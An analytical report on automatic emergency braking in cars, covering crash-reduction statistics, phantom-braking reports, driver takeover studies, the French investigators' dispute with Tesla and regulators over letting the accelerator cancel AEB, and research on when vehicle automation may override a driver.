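In everyday driving, AEB roughly halves the number of crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. Police reports on more than 1.5 million cars support that figure. Evidence about how often AEB brakes unnecessarily is much weaker, and there is very little about what drivers do with the accelerator while it is braking.

### Rear-end crashes

The best estimate comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data through MITRE, a non-profit research company. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) combined nine manufacturers' equipment records with crash reports from 16 US states. Cars with AEB had 49% fewer crashes in which they struck the vehicle ahead (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%). The reduction was 46% for model years 2015–2017 and 52% for 2021–2023.

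Crash reports don't show how far each car had been driven, so PARTS needed another measure of exposure to traffic. It used crashes in which a car was hit from behind, which AEB should do little to prevent. The raw counts give this ratio:

(115,248 striking ÷ 364,432 struck, with AEB) ÷ (467,649 striking ÷ 618,350 struck, without) ≈ 0.42

Cars with AEB are newer and have different drivers, so PARTS adjusted for such differences and estimated a 49% reduction. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be 58%.

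False braking could make AEB look more effective than it is in this comparison. A car that brakes for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind, and the method treats the extra impacts as a sign of more driving. If AEB prevented 45% of striking crashes but raised the number of struck cars by 8%, the calculation would give 0.55 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 0.51, or a 49% reduction.

NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports that PARTS later used recorded mileage instead of comparison crashes for two classes of vehicle and found a 50% reduction, compared with 48% from the older method. If false braking were causing many rear impacts, the older method should have given the higher figure, so the distortion from false braking is probably small. NHTSA also reports 55% fewer rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries, and nearly 60% fewer for the newest cars.

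Every car with AEB in the main study also had forward collision warning, so the 49% includes crashes that drivers avoided by reacting to the alarm. The PARTS data covered what the factory had fitted, but not whether AEB was on, whether it braked or whether the driver cancelled it. If overrides cause crashes that AEB would have prevented, the 49% already reflects that loss, but nobody can work out its size from these data.

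### Older drivers, ice and bends

AEB reduces crashes less for older drivers. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) cites the earlier study's finding that AEB reduced crashes by 52.3% for drivers under 25, 49.7% for those aged 25 to 64, 42.4% for those aged 65 to 74 and 35.3% for those aged 75 and over.

Older drivers are over-represented in pedal-error crashes, so some may be cancelling AEB by pressing the wrong pedal, but this is unlikely to fully explain why AEB prevents a smaller share of their rear-end crashes. For every 100 rear-end crashes that would happen without AEB, about 65 still happen with it among the oldest drivers and 50 among those aged 25 to 64. To account for that gap, pedal errors would have to cause more than a fifth of the oldest group's remaining crashes. Judging by event recorder data, they occur in 4% to 5% of crashes among drivers of all ages. PARTS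 suggests instead that older drivers may more often meet situations that AEB handles badly, such as another car cutting in, but calls this speculative.

The 2026 report also gives the share of cars with AEB among those that struck another vehicle and among those that were struck. The last column below shows the same ratio as before, calculated from those shares. The ratio is not adjusted for other differences, so only the contrast between conditions is informative.

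| Condition | Striking cars with AEB | Struck cars with AEB | Implied reduction, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 20.6% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Wet road | 21.0% | 36.5% | 54% |
| Snow or slush | 27.7% | 33.8% | 25% |
| Ice or frost | 30.5% | 36.0% | 22% |
| Straight road | 20.5% | 37.9% | 58% |
| Bend | 25.4% | 37.3% | 43% |

The drop on snow and ice fits the stopping distances calculated earlier, although snow can also block sensors. PARTS warns that AEB may be more common in some regions than others, which could explain part of the winter result.

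### Pedestrians and cyclists

AEB that detects pedestrians has a smaller effect, and estimates vary. PARTS found a 9% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users, with a confidence interval of 3% to 14%. In *Analysis of real word safety benefits of pedestrian autonomous emergency braking (PAEB)*, Keall and Newstead (2026) studied injury crashes in Australia and New Zealand from 2016 to 2023 and found 17% fewer collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, with an interval of 5% to 27%. Cars whose AEB could not detect pedestrians showed no reduction.

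Those two intervals overlap, so the studies don't contradict each other. An older US estimate was higher, at 27%, according to *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) from IIHS, an American road safety institute. That estimate comes from Cicchino (2022), *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, which compared cars with and without the system among models that offered it as an option. Buyers who pay extra for a safety feature may also drive more carefully.

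IIHS reported no benefit at night on roads without streetlights, while Keall and Newstead estimated a larger benefit at night than by day. Both findings could be right, because much night-time driving takes place on lit streets.

### Hundreds of reports of false braking

In 2025 a Peugeot 208 braked hard on a clear French motorway at about 120 km/h, and the car behind ran into it. The Peugeot's driver appealed for similar stories and received more than 600 responses, according to The Connexion's *‘120km/h to zero in seconds’*. According to UNECE's *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), France later told UN regulators that its market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports.

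In June 2026 eleven drivers began a group action over phantom braking in a court in Aix-en-Provence. Caradisiac's *Freinages fantômes* lists the Citroën C4, Dacia Bigster, Ford Focus, Peugeot 308, Skoda Kodiaq and Volkswagen Tiguan. Topalidou's *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* (2026) reports that the transport ministry was still looking into possible software or sensor faults.

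These reports are good evidence that false activation happens in many makes of car, but they can't show how often it happens. *Signalements freinages intempestifs*, a form from France's Ministère de la Transition écologique, invites responses from people who have experienced unwanted braking. Drivers who haven't experienced it have no reason to fill in the form, and most of those who have may never hear of it. A burst of news coverage can also multiply the number of reports even if the cars haven't changed.

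Even with assumed figures for the number of cars and the distance they cover, the rate of false activations is almost unknown, because it depends on what share of them drivers report. Suppose that 5 million French cars have AEB and each covers 12,000 km a year, for a total of 60 billion km. If the 600 reports included every false activation in that year, there would be one per 100 million km. If drivers reported only one in a thousand, there would be one per 100,000 km, or about one per car every eight years.

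The reports also mix different systems. Brussels Signal's *Another state launches probe into driver-assisted systems after reports of ‘phantom breaking’* describes cars that slowed on motorways because they misread a speed limit sign meant for an exit. That is a fault in automatic speed control, which drivers may not be able to distinguish from AEB. Drivers also misremember details. The Peugeot's driver recalled stopping in three seconds, which from 120 km/h would require an average deceleration of 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres usually achieve on a dry road.

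A handful of complaints can be enough for a defect investigation, as with the 18 behind NHTSA's inquiry into Freightliner trucks. Investigators first need to establish whether a fault exists, and can then determine how often it occurs.

A true rate requires a known group of cars, the distance they cover and a judgement on every activation, including the ones nobody complains about. A Belgian motoring club, VAB, plans to measure how often assistance systems intervene and how often they do so wrongly, according to Libertatea's *Ce este „frâna fantomă” activată de mașinile cu pilot automat*. (Brussels Signal attributes the Belgian inquiry to the country's road safety institute instead.)

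### How drivers take over from Level 2

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* contains 16,446 clips of drivers intervening in ordinary traffic. They come from 364 drivers and 99 car models, mostly in North America, and each runs from 10 seconds before the assistance disengaged to 10 seconds after. The cars carried a system based on openpilot, open-source driver assistance software, but in about two-thirds of the clips the manufacturer's own system was in control and openpilot only recorded. People who fit such equipment are probably keener on driver assistance than most, and may be quicker to step in.

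Many takeovers had nothing to do with the system's driving. A driver who brakes for a red light that the system can't handle is not correcting a mistake. The researchers therefore sorted the clips with automatic rules and then by watching the video:

| What was happening | Clips |
|---|---|
| Staying in lane or following another car | 6,329 |
| Turning | 4,192 |
| Stopping for a light or sign | 3,090 |
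| Changing lanes | 2,581 |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 |

Reviewers confirmed 6,206 of the first group for analysis. When they relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79% of the time. Software has only a fraction of a second to judge why a driver is acting, so it will not do better than reviewers who watched full video and labelled only what the driver was doing.

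Most of these drivers braked or steered. In 65.6% of those cases, they began before the system disengaged, typically less than a tenth of a second earlier. This is mostly because pressing the brake switches many of the systems off.

The study treats the accelerator separately, because in some cars pressing it ends the assistance and in others it only overrides the speed control. In a smaller sample of 308 disengagements while the car was closing on a vehicle ahead, the driver's braking led to 209 and the accelerator to 15. Another 18 began with steering alone, and the rest had only earlier driver input or none. Drivers who took over as the gap shrank mostly braked. The accelerator count is a minimum, because a clip exists only if the system disengaged. In a car like the Paris Tesla, pressing the accelerator leaves the assistance on, so the same press would not have entered the data.

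The danger often increased briefly after the driver took over. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the one ahead, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

These drivers may still have braked hard enough. If the car ahead holds its speed, the deceleration needed to avoid hitting it is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. Time to collision keeps falling at first unless the driver brakes at more than double that rate. With a 20-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second, the two thresholds are 0.63 and 1.25 m/s². A driver braking at 1 m/s² would avoid a collision, but software that judged the response by time to collision alone would at first rate it as inadequate.

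The researchers also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on another vehicle. In 97 of those, the other vehicle was visible on video but was missing from the recorded tracking data, appeared there late or didn't match it. These drivers could see a danger that the recorded data did not properly represent, which is the strongest argument for letting a driver overrule the software. But they needed more braking, so an accelerator override, which removes braking, would not have helped them.

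### Accelerator presses during emergency braking

The takeover study covers Level 2 driving, and its counts don't apply to AEB, because drivers who take over from cruise control usually choose when to do so, while AEB acts with little or no warning.

The evidence described so far on drivers pressing the accelerator during AEB consists of two crashes, in Paris and Saratoga. Caradisiac adds a road tester's account with the opposite outcome. A Volvo EX90 braked sharply to a standstill, and the tester could not cancel the braking because the accelerator stopped working. If the account is accurate, the car blocked an override that it should have allowed.

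Three events can't show how often drivers press the accelerator during AEB or how many of those presses are mistakes. A designer would need to know how many are mistakes when deciding whether to let the accelerator override the braking. All three events became public because something went wrong. A useful study would have to record every activation in a large fleet, including those in which the driver's foot never moved. Even if researchers observed 300 activations and found no mistaken press, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, so they would need a large sample.

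Some of the recordings may already exist. In 40% of the rapid-closing takeovers, time to collision fell below 2 seconds, within the range where several cars in the track tests warned or braked. The takeover clips are available on request, so other researchers could search them for emergency braking and check the pedal data.

### Treating an override as the driver's wish

Drivers also press the accelerator when cruise control is too slow for them, and engineers have begun to use those presses as training data. Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, tried to predict how hard a particular driver wants to accelerate when overtaking. An experienced commuter made three round trips on a French motorway in a Renault Austral: one with adaptive cruise control and no overriding allowed, one without cruise control, and one with cruise control that the driver could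 override by pressing the accelerator.

The researchers trained their model on 88 manual overtakes and 52 overrides. They excluded overtakes in which the driver used cruise control without overriding it. The driver tended to override when close behind a slower car and well below the desired speed. The model used the conditions before each overtake to predict which of three acceleration patterns would follow, and it was right in 89% of test cases. With a fifth of the data held back for testing, that is 25 of 28 cases.

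Xu and colleagues call the overrides "ground-truth" for what the driver expects. That is a reasonable assumption in this experiment, because the driver knew the purpose of the trip, traffic was light, and someone pulling out to overtake has an obvious reason to accelerate.

Even here, though, how hard drivers press the accelerator doesn't show exactly how much acceleration they want. The authors note that drivers accelerate late and hard when cruise control has been slow to respond. The acceleration their model predicted peaked lower because it started earlier, so drivers pressed harder partly to make up for the car's delay. Leaving out the overtakes that drivers accepted also discards possible evidence, since a driver who doesn't intervene may be content with the car's acceleration.

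Applying the assumption to emergency braking would be dangerous. A system trained on the Paris log would treat 95.6% accelerator on a narrow street with pedestrians as what its driver wanted. The pedal data doesn't distinguish that press from one made during an impatient overtake. The Renault experiment can't show how to tell the two apart, because it had only one driver and no emergencies.

### Judging an intervention afterwards

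To count good and bad overrides, researchers first have to decide whether the braking was needed. A recording can't show that directly, because the braking and the driver's reaction both change what happens next.

People also disagree about what it means for an intervention to be "needed". Betschinske and Peters distinguish three definitions: the driver would have wanted the intervention, the situation was dangerous by some measure, or a collision would otherwise have happened. When a car passes 20 centimetres from a cyclist, an intervention is needed under the first two definitions but not the third.

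They chose the third and turned it into a rule that a computer can apply to a recording:

1. Take the collision that AEB predicted when it decided to brake.
2. Keep the other road user on the path that the recording shows.
3. Move the driver's own car along its recorded path too, but at the acceleration it had at the moment of the prediction, which removes any later braking.
4. If the two would have touched, and did not touch in reality, label the prediction true. Otherwise label it false.

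Suppose AEB brakes for a car that is turning off the road, with a predicted impact in 1.1 seconds. The braking was false if the recording shows that the other car cleared the lane after 1.0 seconds, and justified if it took 1.2 seconds. The rule classes doubtful cases as false so that testers don't overlook a dangerous fault.

Betschinske and Peters tested the rule for labelling interventions true or false on drone recordings of German traffic, using a simplified AEB simulated in software. After they removed incomplete and faulty recordings, 36 interventions counted as true and 168 as false. These counts don't give a false-activation rate for real cars, because the simplified system intervened too often for a production car to stay on sale. At intersections, it produced 169 usable interventions in 602 km of driving, or one every 3.6 km.

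Three people with automotive engineering backgrounds judged the same 204 events and all gave the same overall label to 73% of them. On average, their answers were closer to the rule's than to each other's. This is encouraging, but most of the events were clear false alarms, which are easy to agree on. At least one person gave a neutral or negative response to 21 of the 36 events that the rule classified as true. In 18 of those 21, slightly less acceleration or slightly more braking would have avoided the collision, so an ordinary driver would probably have avoided it. The paper recommends using the rule to support human judges for now.

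The rule is particularly weak for studying overrides because it assumes that the driver took no evasive action and meant to follow the recorded path. If a driver presses the accelerator and swerves around a stopped car, the recorded path misses the car. The braking would then be classified as false, and a narrow escape would look like the correction of a false alarm.

This also requires knowing which object AEB was braking for. In the Paris case, investigators never identified it. Even if the braking were labelled correctly, the driver's pedal press would still not be labelled.

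## The dispute over removing the accelerator override

After the Paris crash, French investigators asked for emergency braking that a driver could not cancel with the accelerator. Tesla and the French government both refused. The United Nations is now revising Regulation 152, but driver override is not among the listed tasks.

BEA-TT published five recommendations in November 2024. Tesla (2025) replied by letter on 24 February. DGEC (2025), the French ministry directorate that handles vehicle approval rules, replied on 9 April.

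| Recommendation | Addressed to | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Make event data recorders cover a longer period, with more readings per second | Ministry | Accepted; promised a proposal in 2025 |
| Log driving data completely, ten times a second | Tesla | Feasible, but should apply to every manufacturer |
| Stop the accelerator from cancelling AEB | Tesla | Refused |
| Seek to remove the driver's ability to interrupt AEB from Regulation 152 | Ministry | Refused; proposed stricter rules on awareness |
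| Tell drivers more about the car's acceleration and assistance systems | Tesla | Refused; the owner's manual is sufficient |

Tesla says that its manual explains what AEB does and how to end its braking, and that customers can take a test drive. The Paris driver received no training when he bought the car. But even a driver who knew the manual thoroughly would have had to notice that AEB was braking.

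### The investigators' reasoning

BEA-TT argues that AEB will always start braking before the driver does, because people need about a second to react. A driver who hasn't noticed the braking is "out of the loop", a term from research on automation. If that driver presses the accelerator for a reason unrelated to the braking, it is probably a mistake. BEA-TT argues that without the override, the Paris car would have stopped and its driver would have stayed in the loop.

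This argument is good for accelerator presses in the first second, which can't be a considered response to the braking, but much weaker for later ones. False braking from 110 km/h to a standstill takes 3.4 seconds at 9 m/s², long enough for many drivers to realise that something is wrong and respond. BEA-TT's analysis questions the override only while automatic braking is being triggered, but its recommendations aren't limited to that phase.

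BEA-TT also doubts that the accelerator is a sensible control for overriding AEB. When AEB works as intended, it has detected an obstacle that the car will hit within a fraction of a second, and accelerating can't prevent the collision.

That is true if the driver stays in the lane behind the obstacle, but the driver may be about to pull out around it. There is also usually more time than BEA-TT suggests. Seiniger (2021), in slides from BASt, Germany's federal road research institute, says these systems typically brake one to two seconds before the calculated crash. Seiniger wants the driver always to be in command, because the calculation may be wrong and the system can't reliably detect what the driver intends. On this view, automatic braking becomes safe once the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle.

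A rough calculation shows when that is. To clear a stationary car directly ahead, a driver must move sideways by about one car's width, or 1.8 metres. With hard steering at 7 m/s²:

time to steer clear = √(2 × 1.8 ÷ 7) ≈ 0.7 seconds

The time a driver needs to steer around an obstacle doesn't depend on the car's speed, but the time needed to brake does. Braking at 9 m/s², a car at 50 km/h can still stop if it starts at a time to collision of 0.8 seconds, but at 100 km/h it has to start at 1.5 seconds. In town, AEB can therefore wait until the driver has almost no time left to steer. On a fast road it has to brake while the driver may still have a workable plan, perhaps with a foot already on the accelerator.

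### Two recommendations of different scope

In its analysis, BEA-TT favours letting drivers interrupt AEB through actions meant to avoid a crash, such as steering or braking. Tesla already allows both. BEA-TT's recommendation to Tesla is consistent with this because it concerns only the accelerator. Its recommendation to the ministry goes further and would prevent drivers from interrupting the braking by any means.

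The difference matters to a driver who swerves. The steering would still work, but braking and turning share the tyres' limited grip. If the tyres can manage 10 m/s² in total and the brakes use 9, about 4.4 m/s² (√(10² − 9²)) is left for turning. A rule meant to stop harmful accelerator presses would make it harder to steer around the obstacle. BEA-TT doesn't explain why it went beyond its own analysis, and the wording may just be careless.

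BEA-TT treats the false braking in Paris as a separate reliability problem, which drivers can't correct because they don't expect it. It notes that Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their safety stars, tests whether AEB detects and reacts but not whether it brakes needlessly. BEA-TT would remove the accelerator override, the driver's remedy for false braking, but none of its five recommendations asks for stricter tests of false activation or proposes another way to make it rarer.

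### Tesla's warning about traffic behind

Tesla mainly objects that, without the accelerator override, a driver could no longer limit the danger when AEB brakes for no reason with another vehicle close behind. It says that above 70 km/h, a rear-end collision could injure or kill people in either vehicle.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 70 km/h, 0.8 seconds apart, and the front car's automated system brakes by mistake at 9 m/s² until the car stops. The driver behind takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The rear car hits the front one at a closing speed of about 39 km/h. If the driver in front cancels the braking after one second and holds the remaining speed, the cars come within about 5 metres but don't collide. An override can therefore prevent a serious crash even when the driver takes a second to use it.

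However, Tesla goes too far in saying that the driver would have no adequate control left. BEA-TT asked it to remove only the accelerator override, so a driver could still cancel the braking with the steering wheel or the brake pedal.

Neither steering nor braking is a good substitute for the accelerator on a motorway. In a typical car at 110 km/h, turning the steering wheel by Tesla's 50 degrees would need roughly twice the sideways grip the tyres have. A fast flick of the wheel would also meet Tesla's conditions, but is risky during hard braking. Pressing and releasing the brake is safer, but few drivers would guess that this ends unwanted braking. A driver who wants to keep moving will naturally press the accelerator.

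Tesla gives no figures for how often its cars brake without cause above 70 km/h, or how often drivers get out of danger by pressing the accelerator. Its argument concerns fast roads, so it does little to defend the override in the Paris case, where the car was travelling at about 18 km/h when AEB intervened. Neither Tesla nor BEA-TT, which argues from that low-speed case, considers separate rules for slow streets and fast roads.

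### Does Regulation 152 forbid the change?

Tesla also says it can't legally comply, because Regulation 152 doesn't permit a system that stops the driver from cancelling AEB with the accelerator. Its letter quotes the override clause in full, but the clause lets the driver override AEB by "any positive action" and gives the kick-down only as an example.

Tesla's own car would break the rule if "any" obliged a car to accept every such action, including the ones named, as Tesla could argue in reply. The clause names the direction indicator too, and the conditions that Tesla gave BEA-TT don't include it. That reading would also leave little purpose for the list of accepted actions that each manufacturer has to submit. The regulation's introduction, which ARAI, India's automotive research association, reproduces in a draft standard, gives steering as another example of a conscious override.

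Tesla sees the recommendation to the ministry as an admission that the law would have to change before the accelerator override could be removed. This doesn't follow, because the recommendation goes further and would leave the driver with *no* way to interrupt AEB. That would certainly breach the current regulation, so BEA-TT needed an amendment whether or not the law already allows removing the accelerator override alone.

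Tesla adds that it couldn't get an exemption for new technology, because the change wouldn't improve safety, and that any other special approval would be expensive. It would need an exemption or special approval only if the regulation forbids the change. Tesla could probably remove the accelerator from its list of cancelling actions and keep the others, though an approval authority might judge those too awkward to count as a real means of interruption.

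### Awareness of the braking itself

DGEC rejected BEA-TT's recommendation on the principle that AEB must not be able to prevent a driver from controlling the car through conscious actions. But it agreed with BEA-TT that the driver's sudden press of the accelerator in the crash should not have cancelled AEB's braking, because he didn't know that AEB was braking.

DGEC therefore proposed two changes to the override clause. The first would set more precise criteria for when a driver is aware. The second would require the driver to be aware of both the automatic braking and the emergency, "if there is one". Those last words would extend the clause to false braking, which the current wording does not cover.

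| Driver who presses the accelerator | Aware of an emergency? | Aware of the automatic braking? | Counts under the current wording, read literally? | Counts under DGEC's proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris driver | There was none | No | No | No |
| Driver correcting false braking | There is none | Yes | No | Yes |
| Driver pulling out around a stopped car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driver who means to brake but hits the wrong pedal | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, if aware |

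The proposal gives sensible results for the first three drivers but may fail for the fourth. A driver can know about the danger and feel the car braking but believe that their own foot is on the brake, and the deceleration would seem to confirm this. BEA-TT thinks the Paris driver similarly mistook AEB for regenerative braking. To exclude wrong-pedal presses, the rule would also have to depend on whether drivers know which pedal they are pressing.

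### How a laboratory could test for awareness

A laboratory can fit a robot to the accelerator, repeat a press exactly and check whether the car keeps braking, but it can't observe a driver's awareness directly. The regulation would have to define awareness in measurable terms, and the laboratory could then test only whether the car follows that definition.

One measurable condition for allowing the override is how long after braking starts the driver presses the accelerator. If people need about a second to respond, a laboratory could have its robot press the accelerator 0.3 seconds after braking starts and fail any car that releases the brakes, as the Paris car would have done. This test would catch presses that come too early to be a response to the braking, but a press after two seconds could still be a mistake.

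A regulation could also require a camera to confirm that the driver is looking at the road, as Regulation 157 does before a Level 3 car hands over control, but the Paris driver would probably have passed that check.

Trials with real people would test awareness more directly, but they would have to be enormous. To show with 95% confidence that a car accepts fewer than 1% of unaware presses, a laboratory would need to record about 300 such presses without a failure. In the simulator study by Lee and colleagues, 2 of 278 warnings to drivers who weren't braking coincided with an abrupt accelerator press. At that rate, collecting 300 presses would take roughly 42,000 drives, each with a surprised driver. Automatic braking might provoke more presses than a warning alone, but probably not enough to make such trials practical for approving a car.

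A more realistic rule would require manufacturers to justify each action on their list with data from simulators and cars in use. The laboratory would then check the quality of that evidence, which is less satisfying than a pass-or-fail track test but closer to what DGEC wants to know.

### What the United Nations has done

In September 2025, France raised the matter with GRVA, the UN working party that drafts rules for automated and connected vehicles. Its presentation covered false activation and driver intervention, and drew on the Paris crash and media reports of unwanted braking, according to UNECE. OICA, the carmakers' association, replied that pressing the accelerator is one way to suppress unwanted AEB. Its representative also noted that the car in the crash had been travelling at 140 km/h in a city, and questioned whether AEB rules were the main cause.

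OICA's argument about the main cause has some merit, since BEA-TT lists the override only as a contributing factor. But the car's speed is poor evidence for that argument, because the car reached 140 km/h only after AEB had stopped braking.

DGEC had promised to present amendments on awareness during 2025. The United Nations list of that year's papers on Regulation 152 includes two French amendment proposals. France submitted the first in January, before DGEC made its promise. The second, from September, concerned the approval of heavier vehicles under two overlapping AEB regulations. France therefore seems to have raised driver intervention for discussion without proposing new wording.

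At the same session, Germany's *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025) suggested work on pedestrians at night, blind spots, and AEB in cases of pedal error. The work on pedal error could have brought the override into the same discussion as Regulation 175, which treats a full press of the accelerator as a mistake.

Several delegations wanted to proceed in phases, and GRVA agreed to a workshop, which France organised on 13 and 14 January 2026. The aim was to improve the reliability and performance of AEB, according to UNECE's *Advanced Emergency Braking and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (2026). France submitted a summary, *GRVA Meeting on Information Sharing to Improve AEBS Reliability* (2026), two days later.

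The following week, Germany and Japan's *AEBS* (2026) proposed an informal group to revise Regulation 152. GRVA approved the group, and its parent body, WP.29, endorsed it in March (UNECE, *UN R152*, 2026). OICA warned that tougher tests could cause more false activations, according to GRVA's report of the January session. More false activations would give drivers more reason to want an override.

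UNECE's *Terms of reference for a new AEBS informal working group* summarises the group's tasks, which include night-time pedestrian tests, higher speeds at which AEB must avoid a collision, and the feasibility of rules against false activation. The group then asked for changes, and GRVA adopted revised terms in May 2026. UNECE's *AEGS2 informal group* summarises the proposed revision, which refers more generally to performance requirements and still includes false activation. Neither summary mentions driver interruption or pedal error.

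The group has some evidence on driver input from a Finnish analysis of fatal crashes between 2018 and 2023 involving cars with AEB, which it received at its first meeting in April 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA*, AEB started braking in only 2 of the 75 crashes examined, while active driver input prevented it from activating in 8.

This suggests that BEA-TT's recommendations may miss part of the problem. They would stop a driver from using the accelerator to cancel AEB braking that has begun, but in these eight crashes it never began, so the change would not have helped. The summary doesn't specify whether the drivers were accelerating, steering or braking. An analysis of fatal crashes also excludes every case in which the driver's input kept everyone alive.

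In June the group discussed how early a car must warn the driver before emergency braking. Australia had proposed dropping the 0.8-second minimum. OICA and CLEPA's *UN R152* (2026) shows that carmakers and parts suppliers supported this and wanted to require a warning only by the time braking starts. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Australia withdrew the proposal after others raised safety concerns. Keeping the minimum gives drivers some time to prepare for the braking, but it would not have helped in Paris because there is an exception for dangers detected late.

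GRVA has meanwhile tightened the rules on switching AEB off but left the override clause unchanged. According to UNECE, an amendment it sent for a vote in June 2026 requires a driver to take two deliberate actions to disable AEB through the stability control.

At its November meeting in Tokyo, the group agreed that night-time pedestrian tests were a priority. GlobalAutoRegs's notes mention no discussion of driver override. They give September 2028 as the date the revised regulation takes effect, which looks too early because UNECE's *AEBS2 informal group status report to GRVA* schedules only the formal submission of the text for that month, and WP.29 would still have to vote on it. The same schedule includes an investigation of false positives, which France or any other country could use to raise the override again.

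## Weighing obedience to the driver against refusal

Removing the accelerator override would prevent some crashes and cause others, so the choice depends on how likely each kind is and how much harm it does. Automation researchers developed much of the theory years before the Paris crash. They mostly studied steering, but their reasoning also applies to the accelerator with some adjustment.

### When a machine may act without permission

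Under a long-standing principle called human-centred automation, people must keep the final authority over a machine because they are responsible for what it does. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that this can't hold in every emergency. They consider a driver who hasn't braked for a car that is slowing sharply, and compare a warning with automatic braking. Their computer can misjudge both the traffic and the driver:

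P(warning prevents the crash) = P(computer detects the danger) × P(it detects that the driver isn't braking) × P(driver responds)

P(automatic braking prevents the crash) = P(computer detects the danger) × P(it detects that the driver isn't braking)

With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, a warning prevents 66% of these crashes and automatic braking prevents 94%. False alarms are equally common with both, but a false warning reduces the driver's trust, while false braking risks a rear-end collision.

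Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who does something unsafe, such as changing lanes into the path of a faster car. They distinguish soft protection, which resists the driver but gives way to enough force, from hard protection, which the driver can't overpower. Hard protection prevents more of these crashes, because soft protection works only if the driver gives up the maneuver.

This ranking is close to true by definition, since multiplying by a probability can't make a number larger. It covers only cases where the danger is real, and doesn't count the harm of blocking a driver who was right. It shows that a machine may sometimes be justified in refusing a command, but it doesn't show when refusal is justified.

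AEB starts because the driver has failed to brake. If the driver then presses the accelerator, the car must either permit or block that action. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？*, explains why deciding whether to block a driver's action is harder than deciding whether to step in when the driver has failed to act. In a car park, hard protection against a floored accelerator is reasonable because the press is almost certainly a slip by a driver who wants to brake. A driver who changes lanes in front of a faster car may not have seen it, but may also have judged it far enough away or be swerving to avoid a tanker that has stopped ahead. Software can't determine which explanation is right, so Inagaki prefers soft protection there and accepts that a driver who is wrong will crash. On the open road, an accelerator press has as many possible explanations as a lane change.

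Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, trace both kinds of protection to aviation. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners normally stop pilots from exceeding set limits on bank and angle of attack, however hard they pull. A Boeing 777 makes the controls heavier near its limits but lets a pilot who applies enough force exceed them. Airbus's approach is a weaker precedent for cars than it looks, because its limits concern the aircraft's own flight, which sensors measure directly, while automatic emergency braking has to interpret a street. Airbus's computers also drop most of the hard limits when those sensors disagree. And pilots train on their controls for years, unlike most drivers.

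### Experiments with protection that drivers can and can't overpower

In *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, Inagaki and Itoh (2006) had ten students drive a simulator at about 80 km/h while answering a new sum every three seconds, which reduced their attention to the traffic. The students drove without help, with a spoken warning, and with a system that acted by itself. This system cancelled the driver's steering if a lane change would have hit a car in the blind spot, and braked if another car cut in and slowed down.

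Muslim and Itoh, in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, compared hard and soft protection during lane changes. Their soft system made the steering wheel up to about ten times as stiff. Their hard system disconnected the wheel from the tyres and steered the car itself.

| Experiment | Hazard | No help | Warning | Stiffer wheel (soft) | System acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
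| Inagaki and Itoh, 10 drivers | Car in the blind spot | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | – | 3 of 20 |
| Inagaki and Itoh, same drivers | Car cuts in and slows | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | – | 0 of 20 |
| Muslim and Itoh, 40 drivers | All within the system's sensing | 27 of 40 | – | 10 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Muslim and Itoh, 48 drivers | Some outside the system's sensing | – | – | 39 of 96 | 43 of 96 |

*Collisions out of the number of hazardous encounters.*

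The last two rows are the most relevant to driver override. When the system could detect every hazard, hard protection prevented every collision, while a quarter of encounters with soft protection ended in one. When the system could not detect some hazards, hard protection had no advantage. In one of those scenarios, the driver or the system abandoned a lane change because of a car alongside, and the car ahead then stopped suddenly, which the system could not detect. A driver prevented from changing lanes had one fewer way to avoid hitting the car ahead.

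The advantage of hard protection therefore depends on how accurately the car interprets the road, and that accuracy is in doubt when a driver overrides AEB. The groups in the 40-driver experiment had only ten people each, but a difference of ten collisions to none is unlikely to be due to chance.

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) found in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* that drivers' faulty reasoning under uncertainty could make soft protection less effective. A driver who feels the wheel resist but can't see a hazard may well conclude that the system is wrong.

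The evidence on acceptance is mixed. In Inagaki and Itoh's study, students found having their steering cancelled less acceptable than a warning, but they accepted automatic braking as readily as a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people tolerate a machine that does what they failed to do, but resent one that stops them from doing what they want. However, *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) reports that hard protection was more effective than soft and equally acceptable. In *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007), drivers accepted a system that acted on its own as long as it couldn't surprise them. A car that ignores the accelerator while braking for a false alarm would surprise almost any driver.

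### A threshold for releasing the brakes

To choose between obedience and refusal, a designer also has to judge how serious each error would be. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a general method for choosing between a person and a machine, based on how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how serious those errors are, and how likely a failure was to begin with.

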